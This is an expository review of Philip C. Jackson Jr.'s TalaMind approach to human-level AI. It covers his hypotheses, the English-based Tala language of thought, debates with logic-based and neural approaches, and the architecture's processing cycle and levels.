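# Philip C. Jackson Jr.'s TalaMind architecture and its hypotheses for human-level AI

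## Jackson's aim, his test for human-level AI and his three hypotheses

Philip C. Jackson Jr.'s TalaMind is a research approach to human-level artificial intelligence, meaning AI with the general mental abilities of a person. Jackson proposes that an AI system think in Tala, an internal language whose syntax follows English, and that the system consist of concepts that can create and change other concepts. "TalaMind" also refers to the class of AI architectures that follow this approach.

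Jackson published his textbook *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* in 1974. Forty years later, he proposed the TalaMind approach in his doctoral thesis, *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Jackson, 2014), supervised by Harry Bunt and Walter Daelemans at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In September 2019, Jackson (2019) announced a third edition of the textbook that discusses deep neural networks, languages of thought and research toward human-level AI. Dover published the thesis as a book that November. Jackson has long experience in software design and development, and founded TalaMind LLC, which also does research toward human-level AI.

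### Symbols, networks and the language of thought

Jackson's proposal grows out of symbolic AI, in which programmers give a machine explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. A symbolic program might hold the statements "all bread is food" and "this loaf is bread", and derive "this loaf is food". Researchers have usually translated such statements from English into formal logic, a notation with a fixed grammar and exact rules of inference, before reasoning with them. A neural network instead consists of many simple numerical units with weighted connections between them, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules, and it is hard to tell from the weights what the network has learned. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks.

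In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system is a physical machine, such as an ordinary computer, that holds structures made of symbols and runs processes that create, copy and alter them. "Sufficient" means that some machine of this kind can be intelligent if it is large enough and has the right organisation. "Necessary" means that anything intelligent will turn out to be such a machine. In *Toward Human-Level Models of Minds* (2017), Jackson gives TalaMind all the computational powers of a physical symbol system but also allows for non-symbolic processing.

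The language of thought hypothesis applies a similar idea to minds. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) defines it as the claim that at least some important kinds of thinking, such as reasoning, planning and imagining, use language-like representations. Philosophers call this inner language mentalese. In Jerry Fodor's version, the most influential one, mentalese is a formal language, and the mind processes it much as a digital computer processes data and instructions. Other philosophers hold that people think in the language they speak, such as English or French. Jackson does not need to settle that dispute, because his proposal is about machines. In *Toward Human-Level Goal Reasoning With A Natural Language of Thought* (2021), he argued that a designer can leave open how the brain encodes reasoning about goals and work from what people can express in words. He calls the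 result a natural language of thought, which uses the syntax and meanings of a human language.

Jackson saw no reason in principle why a purely symbolic or purely neural system could not reach the human level, but he had practical doubts about both. He thought formal logic was too rigid to express everything people can think and say. He argued against relying on neural networks alone because the brain is so large, with about 90 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and because it is difficult to explain what a huge network is doing. The brain's size is a good objection to simulating a brain neuron by neuron, but a much weaker one to engineered networks, whose designers do not try to copy real neurons. The difficulty of explanation applies to both, and it is a large part of why Jackson wants a hybrid in which neural networks support a language of thought that people can read.

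### Defining the human level by a list of abilities

The best-known proposed test for human-level AI is the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Jackson grants that the test may help people recognise human-level AI once someone has built it, but it does not define intelligence or show a designer what to build. He also thinks it may set the wrong target, because it requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person, when being human-like and understandable may be enough.

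Later results support at least part of this complaint. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that researchers there found in March 2025 that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the real humans. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether language models have passed the Turing test and what passing would show. Some people think the models have passed and infer that they show signs of thinking, others agree that they have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and others deny that they have passed at all.

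As an alternative to the Turing Test, Jackson first identifies capabilities that humans have achieved and no AI system yet has, which he calls higher-level mentalities. He then asks people to examine a proposed system's internal design and operation and judge whether it could in principle support those capabilities robustly. In this design inspection, they would read the system's code and examine the data structures it builds while running, whereas a Turing Test judge sees only the conversation.

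Natural language understanding comes first on Jackson's 2021 list, and he regards it as in many ways the key ability because it supports the others. The list also includes imagination, creativity, self-awareness, visualisation, social and emotional understanding, metacognition (thinking about thinking) and a general effectiveness across tasks. Another entry, higher-level learning, covers such things as explaining a new domain by analogy with a familiar one and then testing the predictions, finding ways to debug one's own behaviour, and inventing new languages or representations. Jackson distinguishes this from the forms of learning that earlier machine-learning researchers had studied.

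Jackson derives design requirements from abilities such as curiosity, which he describes as the ability to ask relevant questions and understand relevant answers. The answer to a "how" question is a method, so a system that understands it must be able to represent a procedure, think about it and ideally carry it out. Writing procedures for itself is then a fairly small further step. The answer to a "why" question is a cause or an intention, so the system must be able to reason about physical causes and must also have what psychologists call a theory of mind, the ability to treat itself and others as having beliefs, desires and choices.

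Jackson does not claim that the list is complete. He wrote in 2017 that the thesis did not identify all the higher-level mentalities that human-level AI would need, and the table of contents of his Dover book, *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Jackson, 2019), has an entry for "Other Unexplained Features".

### What an inspector would look for: consciousness

Some sceptics about AI object that a system with no awareness of itself, or of what it is doing, cannot have human-level intelligence. Jackson accepts the objection and concludes that a human-level AI must show at least some aspects of consciousness. To say which ones, he adapts the "axioms of being conscious" that Igor Aleksander and Helen Morton proposed in 2007. On his version, a system must demonstrate six kinds of observation to count as artificially conscious. Suppose a robot is minding a loaf in an oven (the example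 is not Jackson's). It would have to observe:

- its external environment: the oven is at 220 degrees;
- itself in relation to that environment: it is standing within reach of the oven door;
- its internal thoughts: it is weighing whether to open the door;
- time, including the past and possible futures: it put the loaf in twenty minutes ago, and the loaf should be done in ten;
- hypothetical or imagined thoughts: at a higher setting the crust would have burned;
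- the fact that it has observations: it has noticed that it keeps watching the oven and not the clock.

To observe something, in Jackson's sense, a system must be able to represent it and process the representation. An inspector would therefore look in the robot's data for a structure corresponding to each line above and check that the robot's processes use it. Design inspection has a clear advantage over conversation here, because a chatbot can produce the sentence "I was just thinking about the oven" whether or not anything inside it recorded such a thought.

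A system can also meet these criteria with fairly simple mechanisms. If a program keeps a log and later reads it to check what it noted, it already has something like an observation of its own observations. Jackson's 2017 list gives no measure of how rich the representations have to be, so the inspectors must supply one, and they may well disagree.

Jackson does not claim that a system which met all six criteria would have subjective experience as humans do, and one section of the 2019 book is titled "Symbolic Consciousness ≠ Human Consciousness". This keeps the criteria modest, but it may create a problem for emotional understanding, which he counts among the higher-level mentalities. In 2021 Jackson conceded that a system's understanding of the sentence "My goal is for John to be happy" will be limited if it cannot understand, and perhaps feel, human happiness. If feeling matters here,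 emotional understanding could depend on the subjective experience he does not claim for machines. He could avoid this problem because he asks only for "some understanding" of emotions, but it is unclear how much that requires.

### A list that moves as AI improves

The way Jackson picks the abilities has a more basic problem. If they are the ones that humans have achieved and no AI system has, then an ability drops off the list as soon as some system achieves it. Taken literally, this criterion means that no system could ever meet the standard, because a system that achieved every ability would leave the list empty.

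Jackson can hardly have meant that. More plausibly, he meant a fixed list of abilities, chosen because they were "not yet achieved" when he drew it up. The 2021 paper lists nearly the same abilities as the 2019 book, which fits this reading. But whether only humans still have those abilities is then a factual question, and the answer can change from year to year. The book also lists the abilities under "Unexplained Features of Human-Level Intelligence", so if a neural network does something well and nobody can say how, that ability stays on the book's list but comes off the 2021 paper's.

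In the paper he submitted in October 2021, Jackson wrote that no single AI system yet combined all the higher-level mentalities robustly at human levels. There was little reason to doubt this then, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jackson acknowledged that researchers had worked on these mentalities, and gave as an example MIDCA, a system that embodies a theory of metacognition.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly another name for human-level AI) had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought so too, but neither defined the term. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed the model against tests that researchers had proposed over the years. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent in unfamiliar environments with no instructions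 in words, so it has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the environment behaves and plan. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. It also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. According to Johnson, four scholars at UC San Diego argue that current language models already constitute AGI by reasonable standards.

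This is strong evidence on several of Jackson's items. Working out an unfamiliar environment without instructions is a large part of what he means by higher-level learning and curiosity, and the mathematics scores bear on reasoning. However, his statement was about a single system, and AGI Society makes a related point. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof and that the company then used Astra to formalise and check it. What several systems achieve together is not evidence of what one of them can do alone. The scores above also don't measure self-awareness or emotional understanding. The 2021 statement therefore can't be taken as a description of current AI without checking each item, which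 the benchmarks don't do.

Under Jackson's criterion, no benchmark score, however high, could refute the 2021 statement, because a benchmark measures behaviour and he asks for an inspection of design. That looks more like a weakness in the criterion than a strength of the claim. Inspection works best on systems with readable internal symbols, the kind Jackson proposes to build, and may be inconclusive for a large neural network, which he likens to a black box. However, in the 2021 paper Jackson also calls for future studies that compare the performance of Tala agents, his name for systems with a TalaMind architecture, with that of humans and other AI systems.

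### The three hypotheses

Jackson summarises his plan for reaching human-level AI in three hypotheses, and Jackson gives each a name in the book.

The intelligence kernel hypothesis is that people can design an intelligent system as a system of concepts that create and modify concepts to behave intelligently in an environment. Jackson equates such a system with "seed AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that begins small and improves itself.

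The natural language mentalese hypothesis is that those concepts may be expressions in an open, extensible language whose syntax comes very largely from one natural language, such as English. The system would use this as its language of thought, so the language has to represent the meaning of English sentences as well as their structure.

The multiple levels of mentality hypothesis is that methods from cognitive linguistics, which studies language as part of thinking in general, may work for several levels of mental representation and computation. One such method is the mental space, a small temporary model of a situation, such as what someone believes or what might happen tomorrow. Another is the conceptual blend, which combines parts of two mental spaces into a new idea.

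Jackson words all three hypotheses with "can" or "may". They are weaker than Newell and Simon's claim that a symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. Jackson does not say that a human-level AI must have an intelligence kernel or must think in something like English, so a human-level AI built from neural networks alone would not refute his hypotheses, although it would leave less reason to pursue them. One failed attempt to build a Tala agent would not refute them either. A critic would need an argument that the approach cannot work, and the book devotes a chapter to objections of roughly that kind before it assesses whether the approach is plausible.

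The word "intelligently" is also vague. If it means getting by in some environment, a small program in a toy world could confirm the intelligence kernel hypothesis, but if it means behaving with the higher-level mentalities, only a human-level system could. Jackson leans toward the more demanding sense when he explains the mentalese hypothesis as a conjecture that a language of thought based on natural language can support an intelligence kernel in achieving human-level AI. In the same paper, he also makes comparative claims that go beyond all three hypotheses. He says that a natural language of thought would be "ideal" for human-level reasoning about goals, and that relying only on formal logic would be a great handicap. A working Tala agent would not be enough to establish these claims, because it would not show how well a logic-based design would have done.

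## Tala, an internal language based on English

Jackson designed Tala to be the language his mentalese hypothesis calls for, one that a machine can store and compute with. A Tala expression is a data structure that records the syntax of an English phrase or sentence: its main word, the words that depend on it, and their grammatical roles. These structures are a Tala agent's thoughts. The agent builds, compares and changes them directly, and Jackson sees no need for it to convert them to text and back while it thinks.

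Jackson started from the linguist Richard Hudson's dependency grammar, in which every word in a sentence except the main one depends on another word. In *NL, formal logic, machine language, etc* (2019), an online discussion that Paola Di Maio started, he wrote that future research could explore other grammars of English, and that the approach would support other natural languages too. A full Tala would have many thousands of concepts and relations, as many as English has word senses. Jackson expects that developing a syntax for all of English could occupy several researchers.

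### The structure for "I want to examine grain"

Jackson gives an example from his demonstration system, the Tala structure for the goal "I want to examine grain". With all its closing brackets written out, it is:

```
(want (wusage verb)
  (subj ?self)
  (obj
    (examine (wusage verb)
      (subj ?self)
      (obj (grain (wusage noun))))))
```

- `want` is the main word, and `(wusage verb)` marks its part of speech.
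- `(subj ?self)` gives the subject of "want". `?self` is a variable that stands for the agent holding the goal, and the system puts in the agent's name when it prints the goal for a human reader.
- The first `(obj ...)` gives the thing wanted, which here is a complete expression with its own verb, subject and object.
- `(examine ...)` is that expression. Its subject is again `?self`, and its object is the noun `grain`.

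Word for word, this is something like "I want I examine grain". English uses an infinitive and omits the second subject, whereas Tala includes it. Tala's syntax therefore differs slightly from that of English and is closer to a grammarian's analysis of an English sentence.

The extra subject becomes useful when one agent thinks about what another wants. Jackson defines a human-level goal broadly enough to include "A wants B to want C", and the object of one "want" can simply be another "want". Suppose that Leo, one of the two agents in the demonstration, wants the other agent, Ben, to want to examine grain. A structure on the same pattern (this one is not Jackson's) would be:

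```
(want (wusage verb)
  (subj Leo)
  (obj
    (want (wusage verb)
      (subj Ben)
      (obj
        (examine (wusage verb)
          (subj Ben)
          (obj (grain (wusage noun))))))))
```

If the innermost subject were Leo, the expression would mean that Leo wants Ben to want Leo to do the examining. The notation doesn't limit the depth of nesting, so an agent could also represent what Ben believes about what Leo wants.

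A logician could reproduce all of this in formal logic fairly easily. `Wants(self, Examine(self, grain))` has nearly the same structure, so the example alone does not show that English is a better basis than logic. Tala differs from logic in what it lets an agent leave open and in what the agent can attach to a word.

### Vagueness, pointers and broken grammar

The Tala structure for "grain" does not specify whether Ben has a particular sack in mind or would accept any grain. Standard predicate logic usually requires the writer to choose, because "there is some grain that Ben wants to examine" and "Ben wants there to be some grain that he examines" have different formulas. A Tala agent can leave the choice open until the difference matters, which researchers call underspecification.

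A Tala expression can also be more exact than the English sentence. The word "grain" may mean cereal seed, the texture of wood or a small unit of weight, and the expression can include a pointer (a stored reference) to the intended sense and another to the actual heap of grain. Jackson suggests that an agent may therefore not need to work out word senses while it thinks. It still has to work them out when it hears English from somebody else, and the pointers only record the result. In 2017 Jackson added that pointers can refer to other Tala expressions, which lets an agent have a thought about a thought, for instance that Ben's wish to examine grain is sensible.

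Jackson also wants Tala to handle the way people talk, including metaphors, idioms, multiple negatives and ungrammatical sentences. He makes parts of speech optional, so an agent could store "me want examine grain" much as it heard it. By contrast, designers of a controlled natural language restrict the vocabulary and grammar of English so that a program can read it with little or no ambiguity.

Tala expressions resemble the structures linguists use to annotate sentences. In Abstract Meaning Representation, for example, an annotator records who does what to whom as a small graph, which describes the meaning of a separate sentence. In TalaMind, the annotated sentence is itself the thought, and the agent reasons with it.

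Tala differs most from formal logic in reasoning. Formal logic has exact rules for drawing conclusions, but English grammar does not, so a Tala agent must get them elsewhere, largely from executable concepts, which are Tala descriptions of processes the agent can perform. Some inferences do follow English syntax quite closely. Jackson's 2019 book includes a section on natural logic, which covers a version based on monotonicity, concerning when a general word can be replaced with a more specific one. For example, we can infer "no wheat is poisonous" from "no grain is poisonous", but we can infer nothing about wheat from "some grain is poisonous".

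### Jackson's argument against relying on logic

Jackson's argument for thinking in something like English runs roughly as follows:

1. A human-level AI must be able to understand the full range of thoughts that people can express in a language like English.
2. English can already represent that range, perhaps as well as any artificial logic ever could.
3. No existing formal logic can represent it.
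4. A designer should therefore give the AI a language of thought like English, because an AI that relied only on formal logic would be at a great disadvantage.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, since an AI that could not understand what people say would almost by definition fall short of human level. But the premise sets only a minimum requirement. Jackson's list of abilities also includes visualisation, and someone who can picture a knot well enough to tie it may be unable to describe it. So a human-level AI may need representations that English does not provide.

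Premise 2 is close to a tautology, since it amounts to the claim that English can express whatever people can put into English. Jackson partly admits this when he makes the same point about goals. But an English sentence expresses a thought to someone who already understands English. A person who reads "the keys are on the table" relies on a great deal of knowledge about keys and tables. A machine has no such reader inside it, only its own processes, and the argument holds only if English works as well for those processes as it does for people.

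Jackson and logicians disagree mostly over premise 3. Jackson argues that formal logic standardises certain words and phrases of natural language, so anything in logic can in principle be translated into English, while much English can't be translated into logic. He borrows an observation from John Sowa, a knowledge representation researcher, that natural language lets people communicate without being precise about everything at once. His other examples are thoughts about what other people think, about self-contradictory situations and about emotions. Premise 3 is probably true of any single logic that existed in 2021. It is less clear that his examples reveal a deep limit of logic, and John McCarthy's work is a good test of whether they do.

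### McCarthy's case for logic

McCarthy proposed in 1959 that AI programs use logic both to store what they know and to reason about it. In a 2008 paper, *The Well-Designed Child*, he argued that a language of thought should be based on mathematical logic rather than natural language. Jackson discusses his arguments in a thesis chapter on theoretical objections. However, Jackson also presents Tala as a response to McCarthy's 1955 proposal for a formal language that corresponds to English. McCarthy wanted short English expressions to have short equivalents in that language, and Jackson says that they do in Tala.

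The general case for logic is that a machine which reasons from stored facts needs precise statements, and its designer needs to have settled exactly which new statements it may derive from old ones. McCarthy had treated the language of thought as a design problem since at least a 1997 preprint with the same title as the 2008 paper. His slides for a talk, also called *The Well-Designed Child* (2007), sketch a robot child that starts with some innate knowledge of the world, and include a notation for what the child believes:

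```
Value(Beliefs(Child1, S0), Color(Block1)) = Red
```

This means that the block is red in the context of Child1's beliefs in situation S0. If the block is really blue, there is no contradiction, because the two colours belong to different contexts. A program can also enter the context of the child's beliefs and use the plain statement that the block is red there.

So logic can express thoughts about what somebody else thinks, which was one of Jackson's examples. Self-contradictory beliefs are harder to handle. A program can state without contradiction that a child believes both that the block is red and that it is not red. But once the program reasons within the context of those beliefs, the ordinary rules of logic allow it to derive any statement. Logicians have developed systems with weaker rules that prevent this, though they are somewhat more complicated.

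McCarthy also accepted some imprecision. He held that a natural kind such as lemons has no exact definition in terms of what a child can observe, because there may always be more properties to discover, and he wanted the robot child to think in terms of such kinds. In *Concepts of Logical AI* (reposted in 2008), he wrote that human-level logical AI requires researchers to extend the way they use logic, which partly agrees with Jackson's premise 3.

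In his later papers, Jackson replies to the logicians that there appears to be no valid theoretical reason why an AI could not think in a natural language, though AI researchers have mostly assumed that computers should think in formal ones. He adds that Tala can deal with vague statements, with people whose beliefs contradict each other, and with sentences that have both a sensible and a nonsensical reading. A Tala agent may also use predicate logic, or special notations for subjects such as mathematics.

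This is a good defence of the possibility of a natural language of thought. It supports less strongly the claim that logic would be a great handicap, because a logician can make a similar concession and add English-like structures wherever logic is awkward. The two designs might then differ mainly in which language the system uses by default.

### Syntax, meaning and thinking without words

Suppose a programmer replaced the word "grain" with "G17" throughout a Tala agent's concepts and procedures, and added one line of code to convert between the two whenever the agent heard or spoke English. The agent would behave as it did before. So the English word helps human readers, but it can't be what makes the agent's thought about grain.

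Jackson accepts part of this objection. He writes that "representing syntax is not the same as understanding semantics", using his example of the goal that John be happy, and says that the limitation affects all AI systems. It certainly affects logic, since a system can represent `Happy(John)` without understanding happiness, so the objection gives no reason to prefer logic to Tala. But it does weaken Jackson's argument, because a machine thinking in English may not understand every thought that English can express. Jackson intends Tala to represent what words mean as well as how they combine, but he leaves open how to structure its lexicon, which would presumably have to contain much of that meaning.

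The meaning may come from a model of the world that does not depend on language. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, argues that intelligence begins with the capacity to model a changing world, infer what is going on in it and choose actions, and that language later extends this capacity enormously. Mice and babies can do these things without language. McCarthy describes an experiment that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke repeated in 1993 with two-month-olds. An object went behind a screen and another came out on the far side, as if the first had struck it. When the babies had lost interest, the experimenters took the screen away. The babies then looked longer if the first object stopped short and the second moved off anyway than if the two collided. Babies who had not seen the earlier scene looked at both versions equally. The first group had apparently inferred a collision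 that they never saw, and they were too young to have done so in English.

Tenenbaum and his colleagues have combined language with a model of this kind. People read descriptions of tables holding stacks of red and yellow blocks, and judged whether a bump would knock more red or more yellow blocks to the floor. A language model translated each description into a program that simulated the scene. The researchers averaged over a few translations and a few simulations of each, and predicted people's answers almost as well as they had in an earlier study that used pictures.

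A second prototype comes closer to what Jackson proposes. It judges, for example, how strong an athlete is from the results of several canoe races. It first turns the facts into formal expressions with English names such as "lost", which Tenenbaum says are not yet grounded in any model of the world. It then describes in ordinary English how things might affect each other, for instance that stronger athletes are probably more likely to make an extra effort. Finally, it turns these descriptions into a probabilistic program, which calculates how likely each answer is. In early tests, its judgments were closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in English alone, including when the researchers added an unexpected fact, such as that one athlete had just had an energy drink.

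In the middle step, a machine makes notes to itself in English because English tolerates vagueness, which gives Jackson some support. But the final step is a translation into a formal language, the traditional method he wants to replace, and it seems to have improved the results. This is only modest evidence against him, since the work is preliminary and the comparison was with a language model rather than anything like a Tala agent. He can also accept that intelligence needs more than language, because his architecture has two further levels that are not linguistic. The disagreement is over whether English or a programming language should be the medium for the reasoning itself.

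### Representations richer than English

Jackson's argument compares English with formal logic, so even if it succeeds, a third kind of language might be better than both. Drexler (2021) proposed one in *Language for Intelligent Machines*, in which machines would read, write and reason with graphs built from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network learns to use to represent something, such as a word or an image, usually with similar numbers for similar things.

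Drexler argues that a language combining embeddings with graphs can express everything that English can, and more. Embeddings can represent any English word, as well as things that words can't describe well, such as the exact look of an image. Graphs can represent any English syntax, as well as other structures.

Tala expressions are already a kind of graph, with words where Drexler would put embeddings, so Tala would be roughly a special case of his scheme. An agent using the full scheme could replace "grain" with numbers that represent precisely the damp, half-milled barley in front of it. In his longer report, *QNRs* (2021), Drexler also objects that natural-language vocabulary is not differentiable. Neural networks learn through many tiny adjustments, and no such adjustment to "grain" would produce another word.

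The argument shows what such a language could express, but not whether a machine would learn to use it well. Drexler acknowledges that arguing for a large practical advantage would require a much longer discussion. Jackson's best answer is probably that people can read Tala, whereas nobody could check a list of numbers with no English equivalent just by looking at it. He could also add embeddings to Tala, since he allows neural networks at the linguistic level of the architecture. But then he could no longer justify keeping English as the main language of thought on the grounds that it is more expressive than logic.

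### Neural networks that learn English for themselves

Besides finding neural networks opaque, Jackson had two practical doubts in 2021 about relying on them alone. First, real neurons are much more complex than artificial ones, and adequately simulating a brain's worth of them may not be possible even this century. Second, children develop intelligence by talking and interacting with other people, which is unlike how conventional networks are trained.

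Language models have considerably weakened the first doubt. The models of 2025 and 2026 don't copy real neurons, yet they handle idioms, vague remarks and broken grammar, which is much of what Jackson wanted Tala's flexible syntax to do. They learned this from text, without a hand-written English grammar. A comprehensive Tala syntax, which Jackson thought could occupy several researchers, is no longer the obvious way to get a machine to handle unrestricted English.

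The second doubt has held up better as a description. Tenenbaum points out that even GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, trained on more data than a human gets in a lifetime, and he also favours building machines that develop more like children. But a machine that develops differently can still reach the same result. A Tala agent might not develop much like a child either, if researchers wrote its grammar and first concepts.

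Tenenbaum thinks the different route has left gaps. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored as high as the top 0.1% of American high school students on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, but could not play tic-tac-toe. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. Gaps like these may not last, and OpenAI has since replaced both models. ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly whether a model can work out a new situation, because it uses unfamiliar environments and gives no verbal instructions.

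None of this refutes the mentalese hypothesis, which is only that an English-like language may serve as a language of thought. Recent models lend it some support, since many of them solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before answering. This is a loose kind of natural language of thought, but it is not Tala, because the steps are strings of text without pointers to word senses or referents, and a neural network does all the interpreting. Still, it makes the logicians' doubts about reasoning in English look weaker than they did when Jackson wrote his thesis.

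Language models remove one reason for building Tala by hand. A developer could now try having a language model write the Tala structures, much as Tenenbaum's group has one write programs. The agent would then need Tala more to keep its thoughts in a form that people can read and check than to understand English.

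## Concepts that act on concepts, and the three levels of the architecture

A Tala sentence has an effect only when something acts on it, and in Jackson's design that is usually another Tala expression. The system is an intelligence kernel because its expressions can act on one another in this way.

Yudkowsky's seed AI has to do more than an intelligence kernel, though Jackson equates the two. An intelligence kernel only has to modify concepts, as an agent does when it revises its method for drying grain. A seed AI would also have to get better at revising methods, so that each improvement helped it find more.

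A seed AI can also rewrite its own program code. A Tala agent needs an interpreter, an ordinary program that reads and executes Tala structures, and Jackson allows the designer to use other symbolic languages for it. Unless the agent can rewrite the interpreter too, some of its design stays fixed. This may not matter much for reaching the human level, since people can't redesign their neurons either, but it matters more if the agent is supposed to keep improving itself.

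### One processing cycle

A Tala agent stores its concepts in its conceptual framework. In his 2019 book, Jackson gives this framework separate places for the agent's perceived reality, goals, thoughts, memory of events, general knowledge and executable concepts, among other things.

The steps of an executable concept can include conditions and repetitions. The conditions can test what the agent perceives, what it wants or anything else in the framework. One of the executable concepts in Jackson's demonstration is "If someone gives me X And I want to examine X Then examine X." Suppose that Ben has the goal of examining grain, and Leo gives him some. The cycle then runs roughly as follows:

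1. The percept "Leo gives grain to Ben" enters Ben's conceptual framework, already in the form of a Tala structure.
2. Ben's system compares the percept with the conditions of his executable concepts. It fits "someone gives me X" if "someone" is Leo, "me" is Ben and X is grain.
3. With X filled in, the second condition becomes "I want to examine grain". The system searches Ben's current goals and finds a match.
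4. Both conditions hold, so Ben examines the grain. This may lead to new percepts, which start another cycle.
5. The system detects that Ben has achieved his goal and deletes it.

If Ben did not want to examine grain, the second condition would fail and he would do nothing under this rule. Other executable concepts produce thoughts or goals instead of actions. For example, an agent that thinks people might prefer a thick, soft version of some flat food will ask itself how to make one and adopt the goal of making it.

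The demonstration handles goals in a fairly basic way. It prevents two executable concepts from working on the same goal, but achieving one goal has no automatic effect on others, and the system doesn't drop goals that have become pointless. If Ben wanted to examine grain only to find out whether people can eat it, and Leo told him, Ben would still want to examine it. Jackson left these functions out because other researchers had already studied them, which is reasonable for a prototype.

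Programmers have used similar cycles for decades in production systems, which apply an if-then rule (a "production rule") whenever its conditions match the data. Jackson describes executable concepts as a generalisation of production rules. His addition is to express the rules in the same language as the agent's other thoughts, so the agent can think about a rule the way it thinks about grain.

### How one executable concept can change another

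Suppose that Ben's process for examining food has two steps (the example is not Jackson's):

```
To examine X:
  look at X
  taste X
```

Ben tastes some mouldy grain and is ill. He also has an executable concept for revising processes: if a step in a process made me ill, insert a safety check before that step. Its conditions match Ben's memory of the illness and the second line of the process above. Its action is to edit the process, which is a data structure like any other:

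```
To examine X:
  look at X
  ask Leo whether X is safe
  taste X
```

The next time someone gives Ben something to examine, he will ask before tasting it. In the demonstration, an agent revises its process for making bread in a broadly similar way, and Jackson presents this as groundwork for self-programming.

The mechanism is sound and isn't difficult to build. But Ben's revision was useful because somebody had given him a sensible rule for revising processes. A rule that deleted the "look" step would have run just as smoothly. Ben could have a further concept for improving his revision rules, but that concept would also need a source. Jackson acknowledges that all the concepts in the demonstration are predefined.

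Jackson also says that a Tala agent's conceptual processes could be computationally universal, meaning that they could carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. The design therefore does not rule out a human-level program, if one exists. However, ordinary programming languages are universal too, and writing a program in one of them does not by itself enable the program to improve itself. In the same paper, Jackson grants that one can also argue from universality for purely symbolic systems and, in a similar way, for neural networks, so universality gives no reason to prefer TalaMind to these rivals.

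Universality also doesn't help an agent find the program it needs. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, with 10 options for each. There are 10^20 possible versions, and an agent testing a million per second would need about three million years to try them all. The agent has to know which changes are worth trying and how to tell whether they worked. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert similarly wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972) that an agent able to solve new problems must know, to some extent, how to plan, test and modify procedures.

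An agent can easily test a recipe by baking a loaf and seeing how it turns out. Testing a change to its own reasoning is harder, since a bad change may also damage the agent's ability to notice that something is wrong. Jackson's answer, higher-level learning, is the right kind, but it names abilities that a designer still has to build. Jackson says that much work remains before a functioning TalaMind system has either this kind of learning or self-programming.

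### Three levels, adapted from Gärdenfors

Everything described so far happens at the linguistic level, the top level of the architecture. Below it are the archetype level, for categories, and the associative level, which would normally connect the agent to the outside world. The examples in this table are not Jackson's.

| Level | What it holds | An agent's concept of bread |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Tala expressions, the conceptual framework and executable concepts | The sentence "bread is food that people make from grain" |
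| Archetype | Cognitive categories | A typical loaf, with flatbread and breadsticks as less typical cases |
| Associative | Neural networks and other statistical processing | A network that has learned what loaves look like in camera images |

Jackson lists several ways to represent categories at the archetype level. One is a conceptual space, in which each dimension is a quality and each thing has a position. If the dimensions were thickness and softness, a flatbread and a sandwich loaf would be far apart, and an agent could place a new bread between them without having a word for it. Another is a radial category, which has a central case and variants that extend from it. A common example is "mother", whose variants include stepmothers and adoptive mothers. A third is an image schema, a simple pattern from bodily experience, such as one thing being inside another.

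The three levels come from a 1995 paper by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors on how people generalise from observations. According to Jackson, Gärdenfors distinguished linguistic, conceptual and subconceptual ways of describing observations. Jackson regards all three levels as conceptual, because a sentence or a pattern in a neural network can also represent a concept, so he renamed the middle level "archetype" and the bottom one "associative". At the linguistic level, Gärdenfors had concentrated on descriptions in formal languages, and Jackson added the Tala language, the conceptual framework, and the processes that operate on it.

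This is a larger change than the new names suggest. Once the levels are parts of an architecture, the designer has to specify what passes between them. Three ways of describing an observation don't require this, because they don't have to be separate parts of a machine, just as a physicist and a cook can describe the same loaf.

Jackson allows a structure at one level to refer to a structure at another, but he does not prescribe how to build the archetype and associative levels. He describes the integration of neural networks as a topic for ongoing and future research. He lets designers use neural networks at all three levels and accepts that other researchers might move some of his linguistic-level devices down to the archetype level.

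This weakens the proposal considerably. In the cycle above, Ben's percept arrived as a finished sentence. A robot would have to produce "Leo gives grain to Ben" from a changing camera image. To do so, it would have to recognise Leo, the grain and the act of giving, and decide that these matter more than the colour of the sack. The lower levels would also have to supply much of the meaning of "grain", since the English word alone can't. Jackson's architecture assigns both tasks to the lower levels but doesn't specify how to do either.

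The openness also makes the architecture difficult to test. If a Tala agent with a powerful neural network at every level performed well, it would be hard to tell how much Tala contributed. But Jackson's caution now looks fairly sensible. Neural networks for vision and language have improved enormously since 2014, and a designer can use them without contradicting anything he wrote, though the designer still has to work out how to connect the levels.

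### Four devices from cognitive linguistics

Four of the methods Jackson takes from cognitive linguistics are especially important for how a Tala agent would understand a sentence and imagine a situation.

A semantic domain is a body of related knowledge that gives a word its sense. "Tuesday", for example, means little to someone who has never heard of the seven-day week. In Jackson's demonstration, the agent's framework keeps track of its current domains. One rule applies when an agent thinks somebody is asking for more of X for experiments, and it requires X to be in a current domain. This presumably helps the agent work out what X is.

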